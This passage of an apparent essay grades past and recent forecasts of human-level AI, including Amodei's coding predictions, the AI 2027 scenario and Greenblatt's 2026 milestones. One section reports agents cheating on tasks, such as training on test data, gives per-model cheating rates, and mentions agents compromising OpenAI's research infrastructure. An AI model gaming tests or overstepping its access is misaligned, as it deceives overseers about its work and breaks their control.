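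Other researchers were more careful. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% after more than 50 years. About three in five therefore expected them by 2022, which was too early.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for patterns in 95 dated predictions made since 1950. To compare them, Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint of a range, the year by which the forecaster gave a 50% chance, or the median answer from a group of experts. The predictions commonly differed by fifty years. A little over a third put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

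Armstrong and Sotala also found that experts' predictions looked the same as those of non-experts, but only because they had misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) identified the mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. When Armstrong regrouped the data, 54% of researchers working on AGI had predicted dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of other AI researchers.

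### What old failures can show about a forecast from 2025

The number of failed predictions is very weak evidence of when human-level AI will arrive. Every prediction that comes due before then fails, so the record would consist entirely of failures even on the day before such AI arrived.

In 1957 Herbert Simon predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. Many early researchers believed that a program able to play great chess would have the core of human intelligence. Yet when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, it could do little besides play chess. A forecaster who assumes that AI's progress in programming will extend to all office work may be repeating this mistake. The comparison is not exact, because the language models that write programs can also translate documents and answer letters.

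Forecasters today also have far more evidence to use. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts judge well when they quickly learn whether they were right. Simon had no measure of progress towards general intelligence, while a forecaster in 2025 could check last year's expectations against new benchmark scores every few months. Armstrong and Sotala also discuss the suspicion that forecasters choose dates 15 to 25 years away because nobody will check their predictions during their careers. Amodei can't have had that motive, since he named a period that would begin within a year.

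Past predictions give a reason to discount dates that people volunteer in public. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a cleaned version of the same data with 65 predictions, surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people. Among predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 for researchers working on AGI and 2051 for other AI researchers. The head of an AI company who announces a date belongs to the group that gave early dates long before language models worked well. The size of the effect is uncertain, because the sample is small and Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the forecasts come from three groups of people.

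### Musk and Altman on 2025

Shorter-term forecasts are a better test because many made since 2023 can already be checked. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks eleven of what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the prediction that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The four that failed included predictions by Musk, Altman and Amodei.

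Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any single human in 2025 was the clearest failure. At the end of that year, the best public models still failed about half of METR's software tasks that take a skilled person five hours.

Altman made a more modest prediction in January 2025, when he wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reports that little of this happened in shopping and web browsing. Agentic browsers from OpenAI and Perplexity struggled to find users, and a trial of OpenAI's checkout agent with Walmart gave disappointing results.

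Programmers did adopt agents. Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $500 million a year by September 2025 and more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026. Agents had begun to change the output of software companies, though not that of most other employers. Since the prediction said "first" and "may", calling it "missed" is too harsh.

### AI writing 90% of the code

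Amodei made his most disputed short-term prediction on 10 March 2025, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). He described a world "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code" and said, "I think we'll be there in three to six months". He added that in twelve months AI might be writing "essentially all of the code". The deadlines were therefore September 2025 and March 2026.

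The 90% prediction came true at Anthropic, though perhaps not on time. In January 2026, according to Observer, Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. The next month Amodei told Patel that the prediction had come true "at least at some places", meaning Anthropic and many users of its models. Both statements came at least four months after the September deadline, and neither shows when the share passed 90%.

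But Amodei had not limited the prediction to Anthropic. He spoke of "the code", which most listeners would take to mean code in general, and by February 2026 he was not claiming that the prediction had come true for code in general. He said large companies adopt a new tool many months after small ones because lawyers have to approve it and somebody has to set it up for everyone. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, thezvi calls the prediction "still clearly wrong" and attributes much of the error to overestimating how fast programmers would adopt AI. He adds that people who expected nothing dramatic in AI programming were further off.

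Amodei's main defence was that people had misunderstood him. He told Patel that the share of lines AI writes is "a very weak criterion" and a poor guide to how many engineers a company needs. He described a series of harder thresholds: AI writing all of the lines, then doing 90% of an engineer's tasks from end to end, then doing all of today's tasks, and finally reducing demand for engineers by 90%. Patel had similarly noted that one could also say compilers, which translate code into machine instructions, write all software.

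This defence is fair about jobs. In March 2025 Amodei said that programmers would still have to decide what to build and whether a design was secure, and that this would make them more productive for a while. But the defence doesn't justify the predicted date for the industry as a whole.

If Amodei was mostly wrong about adoption, his error casts little doubt on his forecast of what AI will be able to do, and the 2026–2027 claim requires only that one capable system exist. But the episode also shows that AI can reach a striking milestone and still be far from doing the whole job. In October 2026, long after AI had begun to write nearly all of Anthropic's code, OpenAI's agents completed fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own.

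At Davos in January 2026, Amodei said he expected AI to handle most software engineering from start to finish within six to twelve months, or by January 2027 at the latest. OpenAI's figures suggest that this will also happen later than he predicted, at least outside Anthropic.

Amodei's longer-range forecasts have done better. In August 2023 he forecast a model that could pass for a well-educated person in an hour's conversation, and Patel considers that basically accurate. thezvi thinks it is still very easy to tell a model from a person, but that the model's conversation is at least as good on most topics.

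At the March 2025 event, Amodei also made a longer-term forecast that attracted less attention. He was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that models would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any remote work within two, three or maybe four years, which means between March 2027 and March 2029. Four days earlier, his company had written that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027.

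### Todd's scores for forecasters

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, checked a wider set of forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). He concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most over the previous 18 months, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. He found that only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much.

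Many of the forecasts come from the LEAP panel, which Todd joined in August 2025:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, programming contests | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
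| Work tasks done with AI's help | most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd was more optimistic than most panellists about FrontierMath, but AI almost reached his predicted 2030 score in 2026. He may have overestimated the revenue of the leading AI companies, for which his median forecast was $225 billion by the end of 2026. He and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

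The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium problem in September 2026, about 28 years before the median estimate. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve such a problem by the end of 2027, because he expected a gap between solving problems with known answers and solving those that need a new idea. Armstrong and Sotala had used famous open problems in mathematics as examples of work whose timing nobody can predict, because it depends more on insight than on steady effort.

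Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes. AI began improving faster in 2024, and he assumed the pace would fall about halfway back to the earlier trend. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. At low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who sees the first rise and adds two points a year will expect a score of 10% to reach 12% instead of 20%.

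Todd suggests a rule of thumb that what company leaders said would happen in six months tended to happen in six to eighteen, or one to three times the stated wait. In January 2025 Amodei predicted 2026–2027, and the middle of that period was 23 months away. Applying the rule gives a range from January 2027 to autumn 2030, most of which is after the predicted period. The calculation is crude, because Todd's rule comes from predictions about the next few months, and a forecast of AI that outperforms nearly everyone covers far more than the next model.

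Todd's conclusion that "almost everyone" was too slow is also somewhat too strong. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a different survey and found that the median forecasts were mostly good:

| Benchmark | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, computer security tasks | 62% | 82% |
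| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real programs | 88% | 81% |

These forecasters predicted FrontierMath almost exactly and were too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified. They underestimated progress on the other two, and underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. In a 2016 survey, 352 AI researchers estimated when AI would reach 32 milestones. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that they had been "just right" on the whole. Forecasters have not always underestimated the pace of AI progress, but most of their errors since 2025 have been underestimates.

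### How the authors graded *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is unusually easy to check because it contains many numerical predictions. In the scenario, AI takes over programming completely around the start of 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's figures for 2025 with what happened. A grade of 100% means that real progress matched the scenario's pace, and 50% means that it was half as fast.

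In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo put the overall pace of progress at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July using newer data, and in August Lifland and colleagues estimated 70–90%. The February figure is an average over categories of predictions. Treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but Lifland and Kokotajlo considered this method less reliable.

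The scenario's individual predictions varied widely in accuracy. It predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the score reached only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted. AI also sped up AI research less than predicted, mainly because the scenario's initial estimate of the speed-up was too high.

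The prediction about METR's 80% time horizon received two grades. Progress was 104% as fast as in a typical run of the authors' original model, but only 66% as fast as on their published graph, which contained an error. The fairer grade for the published forecast is 66%, because readers in 2025 saw the graph and outsiders could not have known that the model might have been sounder.

Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged most of the scenario's descriptions to be on schedule. The scenario correctly predicted that in 2025 personal-assistant agents would be impressive in demonstrations but few people would use them, while programming agents would begin to change their users' work.

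If events continue at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, the events it places at the end of 2027 will happen between about May 2028 and March 2029. That would be too late for the 2026–2027 claim, but still a good result for a scenario that many readers dismissed as science fiction. The calculation assumes a constant pace, but in the scenario progress accelerates sharply during 2027 as AI takes over research. The grades cover only 2025 and early 2026, so they don't test that part.

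### Dates that moved later, then earlier

The scenario's authors did not keep to its dates. They had described the course of events that seemed most likely to them, and their median dates, which allow for many possible delays, were later than those in the story. By December 2025 their median dates for an Automated Coder, the AI that a company would choose over its human software engineers, were two to five years later than the story's. During 2026 they moved earlier again:

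| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

Observer reported in April that the authors now expected AGI between 2029 and 2032. Those years match their December medians for an Automated Coder, an earlier and easier milestone than AGI. By April the authors had also published new dates and were becoming less doubtful, but readers could easily conclude the opposite.

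*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains the April change. METR had published an improved version of its test, and new models had kept to the faster trend. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time for horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three working years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

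In a simplified calculation that starts from a one-hour horizon, reaching three working years, or 6,000 hours, takes 12.6 doublings, which is 69 months at 5.5 months each. A doubling time of four months cuts this by 19 months, to 50, and requiring only one working year cuts it by another six, to 44. METR's data support the first change fairly well, but the second is based mostly on Kokotajlo's impression of one model.

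Kokotajlo's median moved by about two years between December and August, in the opposite direction from his previous revision. Good forecasters should change their minds when evidence arrives, and the group publishes its reasons and its mistakes. But even a careful median can evidently be wrong by a couple of years, which is far too imprecise for a question with thirteen months left to run. The much earlier dates the group published in November may be as easy to reverse.

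The forecasters' full ranges show this uncertainty better than their medians do. In August, Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Halstead's range ran from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. A two-year shift in a median is small compared with Lifland's 43-year range. Most people are less cautious. The researcher Nicholas Carlini asked readers to answer questions about AI in 2027 with ranges they were 90% sure would contain the right answer. For one question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right.

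Other forecasters changed direction too. *AI in 2026* (Das, Shinde and Aryan, 2026) describes how opinion had shifted towards later dates by the end of 2025. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, then thought it would take about a decade to make agents good enough to hire, and Hassabis expected AGI to start emerging in five to ten years. By October 2026, Hassabis had shortened his estimate to two to three years. When forecasters all react to the same new models, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one surprising release can change all their dates at once.

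### Why famous predictions fail when most forecasts are too slow

Journalists and scorekeepers choose which predictions become famous, so the famous ones may not be typical. Suppose that human-level AI arrives in 2030, and that a hundred forecasters have given dates spread evenly from 2026 to 2045. Seventy-five of them chose dates that were too late, but the press quotes the ten who chose 2026 or 2027, all of whom were too early. AI Forecast Ledger deliberately collects attention-grabbing predictions, so its score of one in five doesn't measure how well forecasters do in general.

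It is less clear that bold forecasters gain by exaggerating. thezvi argues that Amodei would have looked better if he had predicted that AI would write 90% of code within two years, because he would still have been far ahead of most people and the prediction would have come true early. On this view, his actual forecast of three to six months suggests that he meant it. The argument seems plausible for his reputation among AI researchers, but an AI company may also gain customers and investors from a prediction that later turns out to be wrong.

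The two groups of forecasts also cover different things, so a forecaster could easily underestimate progress on a benchmark such as FrontierMath while overestimating how quickly AI will advance in offices. Most of the forecasts that proved too slow were about benchmark scores, where researchers give a model a prepared task and a computer often marks the answer. A researcher at Open Philanthropy, writing in a personal capacity, found that forecasters in an earlier tournament on the prediction site Metaculus had also underestimated progress on benchmarks. Musk's and Altman's predictions were about general intelligence and the workplace, where progress also depends on skills that nobody tests and on whether employers change how they work.

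Revenue is an exception, because it comes from real customers and still grew faster than most people expected. That growth shows that AI had become useful to many people, but a company can earn billions from an assistant that is worse than professionals at most of their tasks.

The 2026–2027 claim falls between these two groups. It concerns what AI can do, so slow adoption doesn't count against it, but it is about ordinary work rather than benchmarks. Forecasters' recent errors on benchmarks are therefore only a moderate reason to expect faster progress than cautious forecasters predict.

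Vague wording makes some scores less meaningful than they look. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years and that people should stop training them. AI Forecast Ledger marks this as a failure because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3% between 2014 and 2023. The increase shows that the advice about training was bad, but not whether AI could read scans better than radiologists by 2021, which is the part of the prediction most like Amodei's.

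### "AGI 2027"

The most extreme example of vague wording is "AGI 2027," the full text of the last of nine predictions in *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026). Nathan Benaich, an investor in AI companies, published this annual review of the industry on 8 October. Each edition ends with predictions for the next twelve months, and Benaich usually grades them afterwards.

Most of the other predictions are much easier to check. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) predicts that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule about who is liable for purchases by AI agents. It also predicts that an agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without any upgrade to the model. That would be direct evidence on whether AI can learn on the job.

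Since 2018, the publication has graded 69 of its predictions and counted 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. Even specific predictions can be graded generously. In 2021 it predicted that a small model would match the best score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, with a tenth of the parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The model it credits scored 89.53%, below the best score of 90.88%, and had about a fifth of the parameters, but the publication counts the prediction as correct. The grading has since become stricter. Jason Lee (2026) notes in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that a prediction with several conditions now has to meet all of them, not just the easiest.

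This rule can't help with "AGI 2027", because that prediction has no conditions. Lee contrasts it with LEAP's detailed definition of AGI, for which the panel's median date is 2050, 23 years later than "AGI 2027". Nvidia and OpenAI executives said in September 2026 that AGI already existed, and by their standard the prediction was true before Benaich published it. No evidence from 2027 could settle whether the prediction was right, since people could agree on everything that AI had done that year and still disagree about whether to call it AGI.

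A smaller problem is that Benaich will grade the prediction in the 2027 edition, and if that also appears in October, he will have to do so nearly three months before the year ends.

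## How close AI stood to the definition in December 2026

Amodei's definition of powerful AI sets a higher standard than the 2026–2027 claim, but it lists properties that anyone can check one at a time. In early December 2026 the best public models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. They had speed, one of the five main properties, and parts of the other four. They were furthest from working alone for weeks on tasks that lack a clear test of success.

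### Intellect across fields: partly met

Amodei's definition requires a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. In mathematics, AI reached that level in 2026. In November, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a nineteenth-century question about how prime numbers are distributed.

A result from October refuted a standard assumption in computer science about how quickly a method can check whether any three numbers in a list of *n* add up to zero. The best methods took about *n*² steps, and researchers assumed that none could do fundamentally better. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives a method that takes about *n*^1.9992 steps. For a million numbers that saves roughly 1% of the work, so the method has no practical use. The paper also refutes a similar assumption about finding the shortest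 routes between all points in a network. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the two researchers simplified and strengthened it.

The other example is from 4 December, when an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Mathematicians count two shapes as the same if one can be stretched into the other without tearing. A stricter test also forbids creases. The conjecture was that any shape that matches the four-dimensional sphere on the first test also matches it on the second. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, 2026) describes how the model's six papers construct "exotic" spheres that pass the first test and fail the second. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

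In November OpenAI released solutions to what Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the two big open problems in optimization. An AI model also disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture, and the economics newsletter Noahpinion reports that the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to help him understand the solution. The P versus NP problem was still open at the start of December, but very few mathematicians have settled even one problem like those AI solved.

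Results in other fields are weaker. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026), OpenAI showed that its general-purpose models can design proteins, which is usually a job for specialized biology models. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News, and specialized models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. This is useful expert work, but it doesn't show how well a good biologist would have done with the same specialized models.

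There is even less evidence for writing and social science, because software can't check the quality of a novel the way Lean checks a proof. Noahpinion quotes Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who think that trained people are already near the limit of what anyone can predict about events such as elections, since so much depends on chance. If they are right, AI may never be much better than the best forecasters. It could still be better than almost all humans, which is what the 2026–2027 claim requires, but that would be hard to show. If an AI predicted 62% of events correctly and an expert 60%, it would take several thousand forecasts from each to be reasonably sure of the difference.

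### Every digital interface: partly met

The definition requires AI to use text, audio, video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet more skillfully than the most capable humans. Models can now use all of these to some extent, but it is doubtful whether they are skilled enough, especially in unfamiliar programs.

ARC-AGI-3 tests this with small game-like environments that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1% (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% on a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). On the standard set-up it scored 70.3%, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%.

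A set-up is the software around the model, which controls, for example, how much of its earlier play the model can look back at. Since a new employee gets no special software, the standard scores are the fairer comparison with people, and they are below what people can do. But OpenAI would only have to adapt its software once for all its customers, and that gives the model much less help than preparing it for each new task. The true position is probably between 70% and 100%. Either figure is a huge change in eight months, and AI may well have this property in 2027.

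### Independent work over days or weeks: partly met

The best evidence that AI can do long projects comes from programmers who used it to translate very large programs from one language to another. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a tool for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust. The program had about 535,000 lines, and the work took 11 days with Sumner as the only engineer supervising Claude. He can't have checked it all by eye, because nobody can carefully read nearly 49,000 lines of code a day, or about 100 a minute for eight hours.

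GitHub rewrote the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that one engineer led most of the work with a team's support, and that the AI cost about $120,000, or 15 cents a line. The engineer estimated that the rewrite would once have taken a whole team a year or two. In both projects, people chose the goal, directed the agents and decided when the result was good enough.

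Rewrites suit AI unusually well because the old program shows what the new one should do. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, ran similar projects early in 2026 and described them in Redwood's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering). An agent that can easily write and run tests will find most of its own mistakes, so a bad decision wastes time but seldom ruins the project. In each of two projects, agents did what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful human work. Greenblatt had expected the time horizon at 50% success to be about 4 times as long on tasks like these as on METR's, but now thinks it is about 20 times as long.

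His agents needed some help, though less than an inexperienced programmer would. He spent an hour or two writing guidance at the start. Later he had to restate their priorities, tell them to clean up their code and push them to continue when they treated the work as finished. He thinks 15 minutes of advice a day would have improved the results a lot, because agents make mistakes that are obvious to someone who barely knows the project.

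Agents do far less when their results can't be tested easily. Greenblatt also tried to automate research on AI safety, and got the equivalent of a day to a few weeks of fairly straightforward work. The main obstacle was the agents' poor judgement. They made somewhat bad choices, or rated a result as good when it wasn't.

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Without that direction, its agents still failed at most half-day tasks, and as of August, high-level planning was still a minimal part of what they wrote. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's McCandlish said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the most important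 contributions to training models on its own.

### Choosing the next experiment

Anyone who works alone for weeks has to keep deciding what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared how well models and human experts did this on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data. The person or model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate Claude Opus 4.8 agent coded and ran the experiments for every participant, so that coding skill made no difference. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100 chip within a 120-hour period.

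The 24 experts had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two of them attempted each task, after 4 to 16 hours of paid reading. Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt as the standard. If the expert who made that attempt needed 20 hours of computing to reach a result and a model needed 10, the model scored 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Leading models have quickly become more efficient with experiments, with scores doubling about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of their final results has grown much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of acceleration.

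Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas. None of the models' 540 submissions had a component that was new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts', so this doesn't show that models are less original than people, at least on tasks that last 40 hours. Claude Fable 5.1 had a clearer weakness in statistics. The best experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

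All eight tasks came with a fast and accurate score, which real research seldom has. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's result fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, and the experts had worked with the score available. If Opus 5.5 also lost about half, it would be roughly level with the best expert.

TasteVal doesn't test whether a model can pick a problem worth solving. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) came closer by giving six models seven recent papers on language processing and asking for follow-up experiments, ranked by promise. AI auditors judged 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new, but only 73 of those were also non-obvious and went beyond the original paper. The models seem to be better at producing ideas than at ranking them, since the experiments they ranked first were not clearly better than the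 ones they had written first.

### Why somebody still has to check

An agent sometimes cheats, for example by training on the data meant for testing it. In December the security company Gray Swan (2026) published cheating rates across 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*:

| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
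| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

If these low rates held in ordinary work and each task were independent, the chance of at least one case of cheating in 50 tasks would be 33% for Astra and 88% for Fable. An agent that admits failure wastes only the time it spent, but one that cheats delivers work that looks finished. The employer wouldn't know which tasks involved cheating, so somebody would have to check the good work too. Checking a program can mean running tests, and checking a legal opinion may mean doing much of the research again.

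Jaffe and Sherburn found no cheating in the official submissions of the leading models, which they attributed partly to how they had designed the tasks and instructions. But humans did that design work, and companies don't always get it right. On 20 July OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure.

### Speed: met

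Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes taking in information and acting at 10 to 100 times human speed, except where it has to wait for people, machines or other software. A model that writes 50 words a second is nearly 40 times as fast as a good typist, who manages about 80 words a minute, so a single copy is already well inside that range. Customers can also pay for more speed, and engineers at the research firm SemiAnalysis liked a mode that was 2.5 times as fast for six times the price.

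Whole projects speed up less than individual tasks. GitHub's project took three and a half months, and the engineer would have expected a team to take a year or two, which makes it three to seven times as fast. The definition allows for such delays, though an employer would notice them.

### Many copies working together: partly met

The definition requires enough computing power to run millions of copies. If 500 million people each had a model running for three minutes a day, about a million copies would be running at any moment. More than a billion people use AI, so the largest AI companies are probably at or near this scale, though not always with their best model.

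Copies of AI models already do a great deal of work in parallel. Some of OpenAI's researchers run four or more agents at once. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, agents at the company can hand hours of work to other agents.

There is less evidence that copies achieve more by cooperating. Kanke had models propose experiments alone and in teams, and the teams cost more without clearly doing better. Human teams have the same trouble. Cotra points out that ten people don't get ten times as much done as one. Copies are most useful for work that divides easily, such as translating half a million lines of code.

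### Greenblatt's milestones for 2026

In November 2025 Greenblatt worked out what would have to happen during 2026 for powerful AI to arrive by March 2027, as Anthropic had predicted. His analysis for Redwood Research assumes fairly smooth progress, without a sudden breakthrough. He started from the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI of this kind arrives in September 2027. He judged that AI in October 2025 was about as advanced as the scenario's AI of June 2025, which left 27 months of the scenario to fit into 17 months. He therefore shortened every interval to about 60% of its original length.

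Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. He expected December 2026 to look roughly like the milestone for March 2026. AI would help research engineers as much as if they thought, typed and talked 1.75 times as fast, and it would usually complete tasks nearly a day long.

Estimates of that speed-up have risen quickly. In April 2026 Greenblatt guessed that engineers at Anthropic were working about 1.75 times as fast. In the second quarter they produced eight times as much code as before, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In an analysis on METR's website (METR 2026), Thomas Kwa estimated from this figure that researchers were 2.75 times as productive, but others at METR disagree.

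For October, Cotra started from METR's finding that Anthropic's pace of progress had doubled. More computing power accounts for part of all progress, so better methods would have to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both staff and experiments. If those matter equally, staff must speed up by the square of that figure, or four to nine times, and by more once the easy ideas are gone. Cotra settled on a staff speedup of about 10 times, with a lot of uncertainty. Greenblatt's formula from April gives a lower answer. In it, research speed is proportional to staff speed to the power 0.55, and research accounts for two-thirds of progress. If AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, staff would have to be about 3.7 times as fast.

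| Due | Needed for powerful AI by March 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Engineers 1.8 times as fast | About met: 1.75 in April, by Greenblatt's guess |
| March 2026 | AI completes most day-long tasks | Missed: OpenAI's agents alone completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks |
| June 2026 | Engineers almost 3 times as fast | Disputed: 2.75 for researchers, according to Kwa |
| June 2026 | AI completes most two-week tasks | Missed: over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed needed human help |
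| September 2026 | Engineers 5 times as fast | Plausible: estimates for staff in October run from 3.7 to 10 |
| September 2026 | AI completes most tasks of many months | Missed: OpenAI's agents alone completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October |
| October or November 2026 | AI usually builds huge, easily checked programs from scratch | Close: Bun and GitHub's agent software, both with supervision and an older version to work from |
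| December 2026 | AI does practically all research engineering | Not met by 5 December: AI still mostly assists people |

The speed-up has roughly kept to the schedule, but the length of task that AI can do alone is far behind it. Greenblatt expected the two to rise together. They haven't, because even unreliable agents can save an engineer a lot of time. The speed-ups are Anthropic's and most of the task figures are OpenAI's, but the shortfall is too large for that mismatch to explain. AI does better on METR's benchmark but still falls far short. Greenblatt halves METR's horizons to estimate performance on a company's own tasks. That reduces Mythos's horizon in May from at least 16 hours to at least 8, when the June milestone required about 80.

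The 2026–2027 claim allows nine months more than Anthropic's date did. If the same milestones are stretched to end in December 2027, AI in December 2026 should be where the original schedule had it in July, with engineers working a little over three times as fast and agents usually completing tasks of two weeks or more. AI has probably passed the milestone for engineering speed, but it is far from the one for task length, except on programs that are easy to check.

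Greenblatt also said in advance that if engineers were three times as fast by June and AI usually completed tasks of several weeks, he would raise his chance of powerful AI by early 2027 to perhaps 15%, with even odds by the start of 2031. The first condition may have been met, but the second was not. By March he had already roughly doubled his estimate of the chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2028, to a little under 30%. METR's November report must still have surprised him, because according to thezvi he had expected AI progress to speed up by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

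In his analysis, he wrote that if AI improved faster than he expected but more slowly than the milestones required, as it did this year, he would expect powerful AI sooner than before and Anthropic should expect it later.

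## Whether passing a professional exam shows competence at the job

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated bar exam, the test for a licence to practise law in the United States, with a score around the top 10% of test takers. This was probably the most widely quoted result of the launch, because it seems to support a simple argument:

1. The AI passes the exam.
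2. People who pass the exam can do the job.
3. So the AI can do the job.

Passing a professional exam doesn't by itself show that an AI can do the job. People who pass a bar exam usually have other preparation, such as years of law school and a lifetime of dealing with other people, which an AI lacks. Amodei's extrapolation from school pupil to PhD student to professional has the same problem. How much this matters depends on how much of a professional's competence the exam measures.

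### Four steps from a score to a decision

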